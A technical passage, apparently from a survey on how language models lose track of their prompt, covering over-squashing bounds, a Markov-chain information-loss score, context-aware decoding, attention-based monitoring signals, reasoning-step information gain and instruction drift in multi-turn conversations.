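where $x$ is the token's position in the poem. On this curve, the change halves between the 10th and the 100th token, from 0.041 to 0.020. For a reworded request to write the poem, the corresponding curve falls by only a quarter, from 0.0105 to 0.0078. This control matters because later tokens may be easier to predict, and a token with a probability near one leaves less room for change. Since the control should be affected in the same way, predictability probably explains only part of the drop.

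Halving over a tenfold increase in length corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3, which means slower fading than in Xiang's trained models. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the models, prompts and measured quantities differ. A poem about a hedgehog also stays relevant to a prompt about that poem, unlike a random Wikipedia passage.

The two studies also imply very different long-run behavior. Under the exponential curve, the part of the effect that fades halves every 84 tokens, so almost none of that part would remain after 1,000 tokens. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.6, the effect at 1,000 tokens would still be a quarter of its size at 100.

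The poems are too short to tell which curve is right. When Marklová and colleagues repeated the experiment with more prompts, the same pair of prompts gave a halving time of 33 tokens instead of 84. Across 12 pairs, the halving time ranged from 12 to 77 tokens, and the level at which the effect would settle ranged from 0.004 to 0.025. Their finding that the prompt matters most at the start is much better supported than any particular curve.

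### Over-squashing and the advantage of early tokens

A related line of research asks how sensitive the last hidden state is to each earlier token in a text of a given length. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved an upper limit on this sensitivity:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } n} \ \prod_{\text{steps}} \bar{a}$$

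Here $v_i$ is the input vector of token $i$ and $y_n$ is the final hidden state at the last position. A path moves up one layer at each step and either stays at its position or moves to a later one. The factor $\bar{a}$ for each step is a rescaled attention weight, plus one for the residual connection if the step stays at its position.

Early tokens have many more paths to the final state than late ones. In a three-layer model with five tokens, the first token has 15 and the last has one. This gives an early prompt an advantage, which may seem to contradict the finding that its trace fades.

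Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived a formula that shows how both can be true. For a model with $L$ layers, perfectly even attention and no residual connections, the influence of a token a fraction $x$ of the way through a long context, compared with the average token, is

$$\frac{1}{(L-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{L-1}$$

With one layer, all tokens have the same influence. With two, an early token's influence rises relative to the average as the context grows, but its share of the total falls. The 20th token has about 1.6 times the average influence in a context of 100 tokens and 4.6 times the average in a context of 2,000. The average falls from 1% to 0.05% of the total, so the token's share drops from 1.6% to 0.23%. For a fixed prompt at the start of a growing text, the formula gives the same combination of logarithms divided by length as Xiang's bound.

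Residual connections give the most recent token an advantage too, because its vector can pass directly through the layers. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Chowdhury measured this pattern in an untrained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and found the same overall shape in a trained version. These measurements use gradients, so a high value for the first tokens may partly reflect their role as attention sinks rather than the content of the prompt.

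Barbero and colleagues found that, under certain assumptions, only the first token would affect the output in the limit of infinitely many layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, showed that this depends on how much each layer mixes in through attention. Later tokens keep some influence if these amounts add up to a finite total over all the layers, but only the first token does if the total is infinite.

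They also estimated the mixing in real models of finite depth and used it to predict each position's influence. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, their average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory that ignored residual connections. The idea that the first token ends up with all the influence therefore describes actual models poorly.

The limit from Barbero and colleagues assumes that the attention weights are fixed. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out that this leaves out the vectors that determine where a head attends. An instruction that works by redirecting attention could therefore have an effect that the limit doesn't cover. Xiang's proof allows the prompt to change the attention weights, which is one reason its constants are so large.

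Recent tokens can get lost as well. Barbero and colleagues proved that repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final state by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, provided that the effect of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the change was close to the model's rounding error after about 50 repeated digits. When they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, as the path argument would predict. Adding a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's hidden states further apart, so long runs of identical tokens are an unusually hard case.

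The term "over-squashing" comes from research on networks that pass messages along the links of a graph. It originally meant that a fixed-size vector has to hold information from a rapidly growing number of sources (Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues, *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing*, 2026). *Rep2Text* (2025) tests this directly in language models by training a decoder to reconstruct a passage from the hidden state of its last token alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, a score for word overlap between the reconstruction and the original fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages.

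The topic of the passage survived much better than its wording. In a smaller Llama model, word overlap fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128 and 256, while a score for topic preservation stayed at 0.68 or higher. One likely reason is that a coherent passage keeps returning to its topic, so the last state can reflect that topic through recent words. In Xiang's experiments, the text after the prompt was about something else, so recent words didn't repeat the prompt's topic.

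## Scoring information loss with a Markov chain over tokens

Xiang's method compares hidden states from pairs of runs and gives one rate of fading for the whole prompt. An earlier method, from *Maintaining Informative Coherence* (October 2024), scores information loss for each token separately and uses only the model's output probabilities. Its purpose is to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Wu, Lai and colleagues, who designed it, suspect that models hallucinate partly because they fail to use important words earlier in the text.

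### A random walk through the text

The method treats a text as a Markov chain in which each token is a state. A walk starts at the first token and jumps forward, sometimes skipping tokens, until it leaves the text. Each jump depends only on the current token. Wu, Lai and colleagues allow skips because one word can bring a much later one to mind directly, as "Australia" does with "Canberra".

Let $Q$ be the table of jump probabilities. The chance $V_{i,j}$ that a walk at token $i$ ever reaches token $j$ is the sum over all routes between them:

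$$V = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I - Q)^{-1}$$

CAGE uses almost the same sum to add up paths of influence. Here it gives two scores for each token, where $t$ is the last token in the text:

$$S(i) = -\log V_{1,i}, \qquad \text{loss}(i) = S(i)\,(1 - V_{i,t})$$

The information score $S(i)$ is high if walks from the first token rarely reach token $i$. Wu, Lai and colleagues take this to mean that the earlier text did not make the token predictable. The loss is high if $S(i)$ is high and walks from token $i$ are likely never to reach the last token.

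Take a text of four tokens with these jump probabilities:

| | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 | Leaves the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| From token 2 | – | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| From token 3 | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A walk can reach token 3 directly, with probability 0.1, or through token 2, with probability $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The total is 0.22, so the score is $-\ln 0.22 = 1.51$ nats. Half of the walks at token 3 go on to token 4, so the loss is $1.51 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.76$. Token 2 scores only 0.51, because 60% of walks reach it. From there, a walk reaches token 4 with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, so the loss is $0.51 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.05$.

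The first token always scores zero because every walk starts there, so the method can't detect that a model has lost it.

### Gaps in the definition

The loss depends on what happens to the leftover probability, such as the 0.5 at token 3. Wu, Lai and colleagues want each row of the table to add up to one, so they put the leftover on the diagonal, in the entry for going from token 3 to token 3. They interpret this entry as the chance of moving to a word outside the text, but the formula for $V$ treats it as the chance of staying put. A walk that stays at token 3 half of the time still reaches token 4 eventually:

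$$V_{3,4} = 0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + \dots = 1$$

The loss is then zero for token 3 and for every other token that has some chance of moving forward, so no text would lose information. The literal rule also gives the last token a diagonal entry of one, so $I - Q$ has no inverse. The losses make sense only if the leftover probability goes to an extra state outside the text, from which the walk can't return. The paper's diagram includes such a state, and the example above uses it.

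The paper's algorithm also takes the jump probabilities as an input, and the paper gives no formula for computing them from a model. The description suggests that the probability of jumping from token $i$ to token $j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ as the next token after reading up to token $i$. If so, repeated words can make the jump probabilities from a token add up to more than 1. For example, if the model gives "the" a probability of 0.3 and "the" appears four more times, those jumps alone add up to 1.2.

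Under this reading, the information score also tends to grow with a token's position. Suppose a walk through a 101-token text moves from each token to the next with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the text. The 11th token has a score of 6.9 nats and the 91st has a score of 62.4, although every token was equally predictable when it appeared. Almost no walks from either token reach the end, so the losses are nearly the same as the scores. The method would therefore assign a far larger loss to a token 10 places back than to one 90 places back. Jumps that skip ahead would weaken this effect, but a walk through a long text still has many chances to leave.

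### Changing the next word

Wu, Lai and colleagues use the losses to adjust the next-token distribution $D(t)$:

$$\tilde D(t) = D(t) + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \mathrm{Norm}\big(\text{loss}(i)\, D(i)\big)$$

Here $D(i)$ is the distribution the model produced after token $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The formula brings back the model's earlier predictions, with more weight on those made at tokens with high losses. This weighting works only if the normalization applies to the whole sum. Normalizing each term separately would cancel out the loss, and every token with a nonzero loss would count equally.

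In the four-token example, token 3 has 94% of the total loss and token 2 has the other 6%. Suppose the model now gives "salt" a probability of 0.5 and "fresh" 0.4. It had given them 0.1 and 0.6 after token 3, and 0.2 each after token 2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "salt" rises to 0.55 and "fresh" to 0.69, so the model writes "fresh".

However, the earlier predictions were for a different position in the text. After "capital", for example, a model predicts "of". If "capital" has a high loss, the adjustment makes "of" more likely at the current position, whether or not it fits there. The formula applies the same weights to all candidate words and never computes a loss for them, although Wu, Lai and colleagues say the method favors words that reduce the loss.

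### Tests of the scores

To test the information score, Wu, Lai and colleagues took 500 questions from FACTOR News, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. They replaced the 5, 10, 15 or 20 highest-scoring tokens in each question with a mask marker and had LLaMA2-7B-chat choose an answer. Accuracy fell more than when they masked the same number of random tokens.

This shows that the score is better than chance at finding words that matter, but many simpler scores would probably beat chance too. Wu, Lai and colleagues point out that random selection often picks articles and prepositions. They did not compare their score with surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token at its own position, which is also low for most function words. A score that grows with position might also do well, because the masked words would be those closest to the answer.

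The evidence for the loss measure is a single example, a question about the largest freshwater lake in the Northern Hemisphere that borders more than one country. The correct answer, Lake Superior, had lower losses on almost all the key words than five wrong answers. The Caspian Sea, which is salty, had a high loss on "freshwater".

The pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise if the model assigns "Superior" a higher probability. The answer is the last token, and making it more probable makes it easier to reach from every other token, which lowers the losses. The paper could have used the FACTOR questions to test whether correct answers generally have lower losses, but it doesn't report such a test.

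### Benchmark results

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) describes FACTOR, which tests whether a model gives a true statement a higher probability than false variants of it. Wu, Lai and colleagues compared their method with two others that adjust the next-token distribution without further training. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the final layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favors words that gained probability between the two. Activation Decoding, introduced in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), favors words whose support from the prompt's hidden states is concentrated in a few tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent.

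| Model | Test | Markov chain | DoLa | Activation Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | FACTOR News | 62.9 | 48.1 | 61.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | FACTOR Wiki | 55.1 | 56.5 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | FACTOR News | 68.7 | 50.6 | 67.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | FACTOR Wiki | 60.3 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | FACTOR News | 64.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B | FACTOR Wiki | 50.7 | 55.7 | 48.2 |

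The Markov method scored highest on News for all three models, but on Wiki it scored lower than DoLa on two of them, with a 5-point gap on LLaMA3-8B. Some of its leads are small, such as the 1.2-point lead over Activation Decoding on News with LLaMA2-7B-chat, which is about 12 of 1,036 questions.

The table has no results for the unmodified models, so it can't show whether the method helps. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported them for LLaMA2-7B-chat in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*. The unmodified model scored 64.7 on News and 57.0 on Wiki, about 2 points higher on each than with the Markov method. The two papers may have used different test conditions, since their News scores for DoLa and Activation Decoding also differ by more than 10 points. The FACTOR results therefore don't establish that the method does harm, but they provide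 no evidence that it improves on ordinary generation.

The other results are weak. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognizes hallucinated answers, the method beat the better of the two competitors by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Wu, Lai and colleagues did include unmodified models. Scores on the strictest multiple-choice measure, which counts only whether the best answer comes first, fell for three of four models. Scores rose on two measures that use all the true and false answers, by up to 3.1 points for LLaMA3-8B. The share of open-ended answers that were both truthful and informative rose by at most 0.4 points.

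DoLa may also have been at a disadvantage in these tests. On the strict TruthfulQA measure, Wu, Lai and colleagues report 29.7 for DoLa with LLaMA2-7B-chat, while Chen, Xiong and colleagues report 33.7. Their scores for the unmodified model are nearly identical, at 33.6 and 33.5.

### Why the walk is a poor model of retention

Each step of the walk depends only on the current token, whereas a transformer's predictions draw on all the tokens before them. In "The capital of Australia, as everyone knows, is Canberra", the model gives "Canberra" a high probability after "is" because "capital" and "Australia" appear earlier. In the Markov chain, any walk that reaches "is" moves to "Canberra" with that same high probability. Walks from "everyone" probably reach "is" quite often, so the method would score "everyone" as well preserved, although deleting it would hardly change the model's prediction.

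The method also ignores the hidden states, where a model can keep information for a long time without predicting it. Suppose a document gives a password, continues with pages of unrelated text, and ends with a question about the password. Just after reading the password, the model predicts an ordinary token such as a period. The routes from the password to the answer run through periods, articles and other common words, whose probabilities don't show whether the model still has the password. The measured information loss could therefore be high even if the model answers correctly, so the method is a much less direct measure than Xiang's.

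The method conveniently doesn't need hidden states, and a single forward pass gives all the distributions it uses. But the table of jumps grows with the square of the text's length, and for 100,000 tokens it has about five billion entries.

Later methods that connect tokens in a graph use the model's internal computation. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights as the probabilities of jumping between tokens and ranks tokens by how often a long random walk visits them. The paper tests this on models that process images. In a language model that writes from left to right, every long walk would end at the first token, much as attention rollout can give that token nearly all the credit. The paper's general remedy for chains of this kind is to add a small chance of jumping to a random token, an idea borrowed from Google's PageRank.

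Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on graphs that combine attention with hidden-layer activity in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*. The network detected hallucinations better than other leading methods on several benchmarks. Detecting a hallucination is a different task from measuring how much of an earlier token's information survives, and neither of these papers tests the loss measure from 2024.

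### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding also tries to make a model use its context more, but it measures the effect of the context by removing it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model with and without a document at every step and exaggerate the difference between the logits $z$:

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1 + \alpha)\, z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{without}}\big]$$

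With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary generation. Otherwise it adds $\alpha$ times the pointwise information gain to each word's log-probability, before rescaling.

In their example, a document states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that it has won two. Suppose the model gives "two" a probability of 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it, and "three" 0.4 and 0.1. All other words keep their probabilities, which total 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the relative weights are

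$$\text{two: } 0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.31, \qquad \text{three: } 0.4 \times \frac{0.4}{0.1} = 1.6, \qquad \text{others: } 0.1$$

and "three" now has a probability of about 0.80. The contrast shows how the document as a whole affects each candidate word, which the Markov method can't do. It doesn't show which part of the document was responsible. Wu, Lai and colleagues mention context-aware decoding but don't compare their method with it.

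Shi and colleagues tested eight models, including OPT, LLaMA and FLAN-T5, all from 2023 or earlier. With $\alpha = 0.5$, every model's news summaries scored higher on both quality and factual consistency. The largest gains came when the context contradicted what the model had learned. On questions where the answer in the document had been replaced with a different one, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% with $\alpha = 1$. On a test that asks for altered proverbs, such as "Better late than early", its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%.

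In tests on OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gain on these conflicts grew with model size. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. This fits with Abbas and colleagues, who later found that larger Qwen2.5 models answered from memory more often.

Accuracy fell only for the two FLAN-T5 models on ordinary questions with unaltered documents, from 81.8% to 80.3% and from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to FLAN-T5's training on the same questions. If so, subtracting the prediction made without the document removed correct knowledge.

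*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) argues that the method has a more general weakness because it assumes the context is trustworthy. When a document is wrong and the model's memory is right, amplifying the document's influence makes the answer worse. The paper proposes weighing the two predictions at each step based on signs that they conflict.

A document that adds nothing can also change the answer. According to *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), an irrelevant document still causes small differences between the two sets of logits, which in theory should be identical. Amplifying those differences can change one token and then everything after it. The paper instead uses the prediction made without the document whenever the document seems uninformative. Context-aware decoding also takes about twice as much computation as ordinary generation because each new token needs two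 forward passes, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes.

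## Finding the step at which context is lost

Context-aware decoding has to run the model twice for every token. An ordinary run already produces several numbers that might reveal when a model stops using its prompt, and software can read them as each token appears:

| Signal | Expected change if the prompt is lost | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the prompt | Falls | A longer context, or prompt information arriving by relay |
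| Lookback ratio (attention on the supplied context compared with attention on new text) | Falls | A sentence that has to agree with what the model wrote earlier |
| Distance between the current hidden state and the state at the last prompt token | Grows | New words or a new topic |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | Rises or falls | A hard or easy next word, or chat training |

When a model loses its instructions, its entropy might rise because it spreads probability over more possible next tokens, or fall because it starts repeating itself. Entropy is also low when a model uses its prompt well, for example when it copies a name from a document.

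### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, designed the lookback ratio to detect statements that a supplied document doesn't support. For each attention head, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

where $A_{\text{context}}$ is the average weight on a token of the supplied context and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the average weight on a token the model has generated.

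Averaging attention per token corrects for simple dilution. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 context tokens and 400 new ones, the context gets only 20% of the total, but the ratio is 0.5, as it would be at any length. Attention sinks still distort the ratio. If the head puts half its attention on the first context token and spreads the rest evenly, the ratio is 0.86, although every other context token gets the same weight as a new one.

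The Lookback Lens is a linear classifier that takes the ratios from all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Chuang and colleagues trained it on news summaries and answers to questions, with unsupported passages marked by GPT-4o. Trained on one task and tested on the other, it had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on passages that were entirely supported or entirely unsupported. In monitoring, the boundaries of such passages aren't known in advance, and when the classifier scored chunks of eight tokens instead, the AUC fell to 0.66. A classifier that used hidden states did worse on these chunks, at 0.56 to 0.59, although it did better when the training and test tasks were the same.

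In some heads, a low ratio, meaning more attention to the model's own text, was associated with supported statements. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the response consistent with itself. The classifier performed better with both kinds of head. Its AUC was 0.81 to 0.83 with the 100 heads that had the largest coefficients of either sign, compared with 0.74 to 0.75 with the 100 most positive ones.

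The scores can still improve a response. Chuang and colleagues had the model generate eight continuations at a time and kept the one with the highest classifier score. This raised the share of correct summaries on one news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%. The ratio also appears in newer work on monitoring, such as *LEMON* (2026).

### The Fatigue Index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combine the other three signals into one number at each generation step:

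$$\mathrm{FI}_t = 0.40\,(1 - A_t) + 0.35\,\phi_E(E_t) + 0.25\,\min(D_t/\kappa,\ 1)$$

Here $A_t$ is the share of last-layer attention on the first 64 tokens of the prompt, $E_t$ is the entropy, and $D_t$ is the distance from the hidden state at the last prompt token. The constant $\kappa$ caps the distance term. The entropy penalty $\phi_E$ is zero when $E_t$ is in the paper's "healthy band" of 3.8 to 5.0 and rises to at most one outside it. Marwah and colleagues chose the weights by judgment and gave attention the largest because they consider it most closely tied to following instructions.

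The paper's summary says that the index predicts task degradation with an AUC of 0.95, but the results section gives 0.976 in a table and 0.978 in the text. The test counted a response as degraded if it was among the most repetitive quarter of responses to HotpotQA questions, which meant that at least 60% of it was repeated. This label did not account for wrong answers or broken instructions.

Repetition overlaps heavily with the entropy signal because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low entropy. The table compares the index with its parts.

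| Score | AUC for severe repetition |
|---|---|
| Fatigue Index | 0.976 |
| Entropy alone | 0.954 |
| Distance alone | 0.929 |
| Attention alone | 0.307 |

Entropy alone does almost as well as the whole index. The attention score, which has the largest weight in the index, does worse than chance on this test, which apparently means that attention to the prompt was higher in the repetitive responses, not lower. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that repetition and entropy overlap, and they limit their main claim to detecting repetition. They say the index doesn't cover hallucinations or ignored instructions unless these show up as repetition.

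The index also gives little early warning. Its correlation with repetition was 0.82 to 0.86 over full responses, which had at most 120 tokens, but only 0.38 to 0.43 over the first 20 tokens.

The alarm threshold also makes it harder to find the step at which context is lost. The proposed alarm turns on at an index of 0.50. If a model gives the start of the prompt 5% of its attention, the distance has reached its cap, and entropy is in the healthy band, the index is $0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.25 = 0.63$, so the alarm is on even though the predictions look normal. In the tests, the index averaged 0.81 to 0.83 and rose most steeply in the first five tokens, so a typical response would be above the threshold for most of its length.

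These tests used OPT-2.7B, an older model. The comparison of nine models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, covered only how distance and entropy vary with model size and training. Average entropy ranged from 0.31 to 3.59, so every model's average was below the healthy band. The lowest value came from Llama-2-13B-Chat, which often gave stock refusals. Marwah and colleagues suggest calibrating the band for each model.

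### Attention and distance without a control

The attention part of the index can fall simply because the input is longer. In one test, Marwah and colleagues added neutral filler to a prompt and found that the prompt slice received almost no attention in a context of 1,446 tokens and much more in one of 192 tokens. A slice of 64 tokens would get 33% of the attention in the shorter context and 4% in the longer one if attention were spread evenly.

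Even a real loss of attention to the prompt would be weak evidence that the hidden state had lost the prompt's content, because later tokens can relay that content. The first 64 tokens also often include an attention sink, so attention to them could be high even if the model used none of the instructions.

Distance from the last prompt state has a different weakness. It can be larger when the model keeps an instruction than when it loses one. For example, suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, one for the current topic and one for an instruction in the prompt, and starts at (10, 3). If the topic changes and the model keeps the instruction, the state might move to (−10, 3), a distance of 20. If the topic stays the same and the model loses the instruction, the state moves to (10, 0), a distance of 3.

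Hidden states change with every word, so the distance would grow even in a model with perfect retention. The Fatigue Index uses only one run, so it has no control for this growth. Teacher forcing, as in Xiang's prompt offset, would provide one.

Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to the context. When Marwah and colleagues stored a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, entropy fell further and fluctuated more, while attention and distance hardly changed. They reconstructed one of the 4-bit entropy curves from summary statistics after a plotting error, but they report the same pattern on two other datasets.

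### Reasoning steps that add nothing about the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, a researcher can check whether each step makes the correct answer easier to predict. Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, define the information gain of step $j$ as

$$\text{gain}_j = \log p(Y \mid X_j) - \log p(Y \mid X_{j-1})$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer and $X_j$ is the text up to the end of step $j$. A second model, called the supervisor, learns to predict the answer from partial reasoning and supplies the probabilities. If a step raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its gain is 1.10 nats. If the next step leaves the probability at 0.6, its gain is zero.

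Ton and colleagues prove that once a model reaches an operation it never learned, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer. They assume that the result of a wrong operation gives no information about the result of the right one. This is a strong assumption, since a sum with one wrong digit still gives a lot of information about the correct sum.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B had to compute $3x$, then $2y$, then $3x + 2y$, for numbers up to 100,000. It got 80%, 98% and 42% of these steps right. The average gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so the lowest gain correctly identified the addition as the weakest step. A competing method, which predicts whether the final answer will be right, gave every step the same score of 0.24, apparently because $x$ and $y$ alone were enough to predict which sums the model would get wrong.

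The results were less clear on solutions to harder math problems, in which people had labeled each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for incorrect ones and −0.011 for neutral ones. As an error detector, the method caught 84% of the incorrect steps but also flagged 37% of the correct ones. The competing method caught 55% of the incorrect steps and flagged 18% of the correct ones.

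These gains measure usable information, so they depend on the supervisor. In the arithmetic task, $x$ and $y$ already determine the answer, so the steps would give a perfect calculator no new information. The first two steps have positive gains only because the supervisor can't do the whole calculation at once. The gain also doesn't show what the first model's hidden states still carry, because the supervisor computes it from the text.

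Later methods avoid training a supervisor. *Think or Not?* (2025) stops the reasoning after each step, asks for the answer, and measures how far the entropy over the candidate answers has fallen. This measures growing confidence, which can be misplaced. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5. The next token moves the probability of the right answer to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats in both cases, but the average gain about the right answer is

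$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = -0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Another shortcut uses the entropy of the step itself. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves that the information a step adds about the answer, given all the other steps, can't exceed the entropy of that step given the steps before it. A step the model was certain to write therefore adds no information in this sense, but it may still be useful. For example, "Half of 48 is 24" follows with certainty from what came before, but a model that skips it may get the next calculation wrong.

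*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) instead looks for information about the answer in hidden states, and derives a minimum error rate from the total they hold. For example, identifying one of 16 equally likely answers takes 4 bits, so if the states hold only 2, the model must be wrong at least 26% of the time. The bound depends on the total over all steps, so it can't show at which step the model lost information. Mutual information with hidden states is also hard to estimate.

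Many reasoning steps contribute little. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sampled 50,000 reasoning steps and found that, before special training, a large fraction had gains near or below zero. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored steps by their causal effect on the answer and classified about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps as decorative, meaning they had almost no effect. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

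A reader can't easily tell which reasoning steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) restarted a model's reasoning many times from each step and recorded the share of runs that reached its original answer. Two self-checks in one geometry solution looked equally important, but only the later one had a large effect, raising that share by 0.42. The paper also found that larger models and thinking modes did better mainly because the right answer was already likely before the first step, which leaves little for later steps to add.

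A run of steps with no gain is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using the question. The model may have finished early, be checking its work, or have made a mistake while still using every number in the prompt. The stepwise score shift tests this more directly because it changes the prompt and keeps the reasoning fixed.

### Drift in conversations

Behavior can also show when a model stops following its prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other's latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. They kept the test answers out of the conversation.

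Over 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its own prompt less and less. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen but could infer from the other's messages. The drift may therefore come partly from imitating recent text.

Li and colleagues also tracked the share of attention that one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped between replies. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the share would have fallen steadily with each new token. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that falling attention and drift occur together.

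Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. For the same loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, split-softmax kept the model following its instructions at least as well as repeating the system prompt did. More attention to the prompt seems to help, whatever caused the drift. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to obey their system prompts. The training rewarded obedience and usefulness, not attention, but the models still came to attend more to the system prompt.

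Drift also appears in somewhat newer models. In conversations where users could add or cancel instructions, *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed 89% of its active instructions in the first turn and 65% in the eighth. Asking the model to list its active instructions before each answer made it less likely to follow them. Only 0.3% of the lists were completely correct, so keeping track of the instructions was part of the problem.

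*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model's behavior drifted from a reference that stayed consistent with the goal. The drift leveled off, and reminders reduced it.

In a study of simulated students, however, the decline continued to the end of the conversation. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD who describe their school day to a friend. Four AI judges rated the student's symptoms after every four turns, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 after 4 turns to 7.6 after 28.

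Each of the interventions they tested slowed the later decline:

- A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt reduced the rate by 22% to 27%.
- Repeating the whole persona reduced it by 35% to 38%.
- Instructions about which symptoms to show more or less reduced it by 87%.

The short reminder contained no information about the persona, so the models must still have been able to find it in the context. The large effect of the specific instructions is harder to interpret, because the model that wrote them saw ratings from the same judges who measured the outcome. The judges also saw only the latest four messages, so a student who had already described losing homework might have no reason to mention it again and would then get a lower score while still in character.

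### Rules that models can repeat but don't follow

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduces DriftBench, a benchmark that tests whether models break rules they can still state. A model receives a research brief with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit, and writes a proposal. Over six turns, the user asks it to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. After each of the first five turns, the model is asked to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. This exchange stays out of the main conversation, so it can't serve as a reminder.

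Across seven models, the restatements were 97.3% accurate. Most of the errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers hit a length limit. When Kruthof reran that model's final restatements with a higher limit, all of them passed. The table shows how often models gave a correct restatement but wrote a final proposal that did not fully meet the constraints, according to two AI judges.

| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
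|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The percentages in the table depend heavily on the judge. Most of the failures were mild, and the Opus judge rated 91% of them as stretching a constraint without clearly breaking it. Human raters found a clear violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn. The increase is therefore real, even if the percentages overstate how often models openly break the rules.

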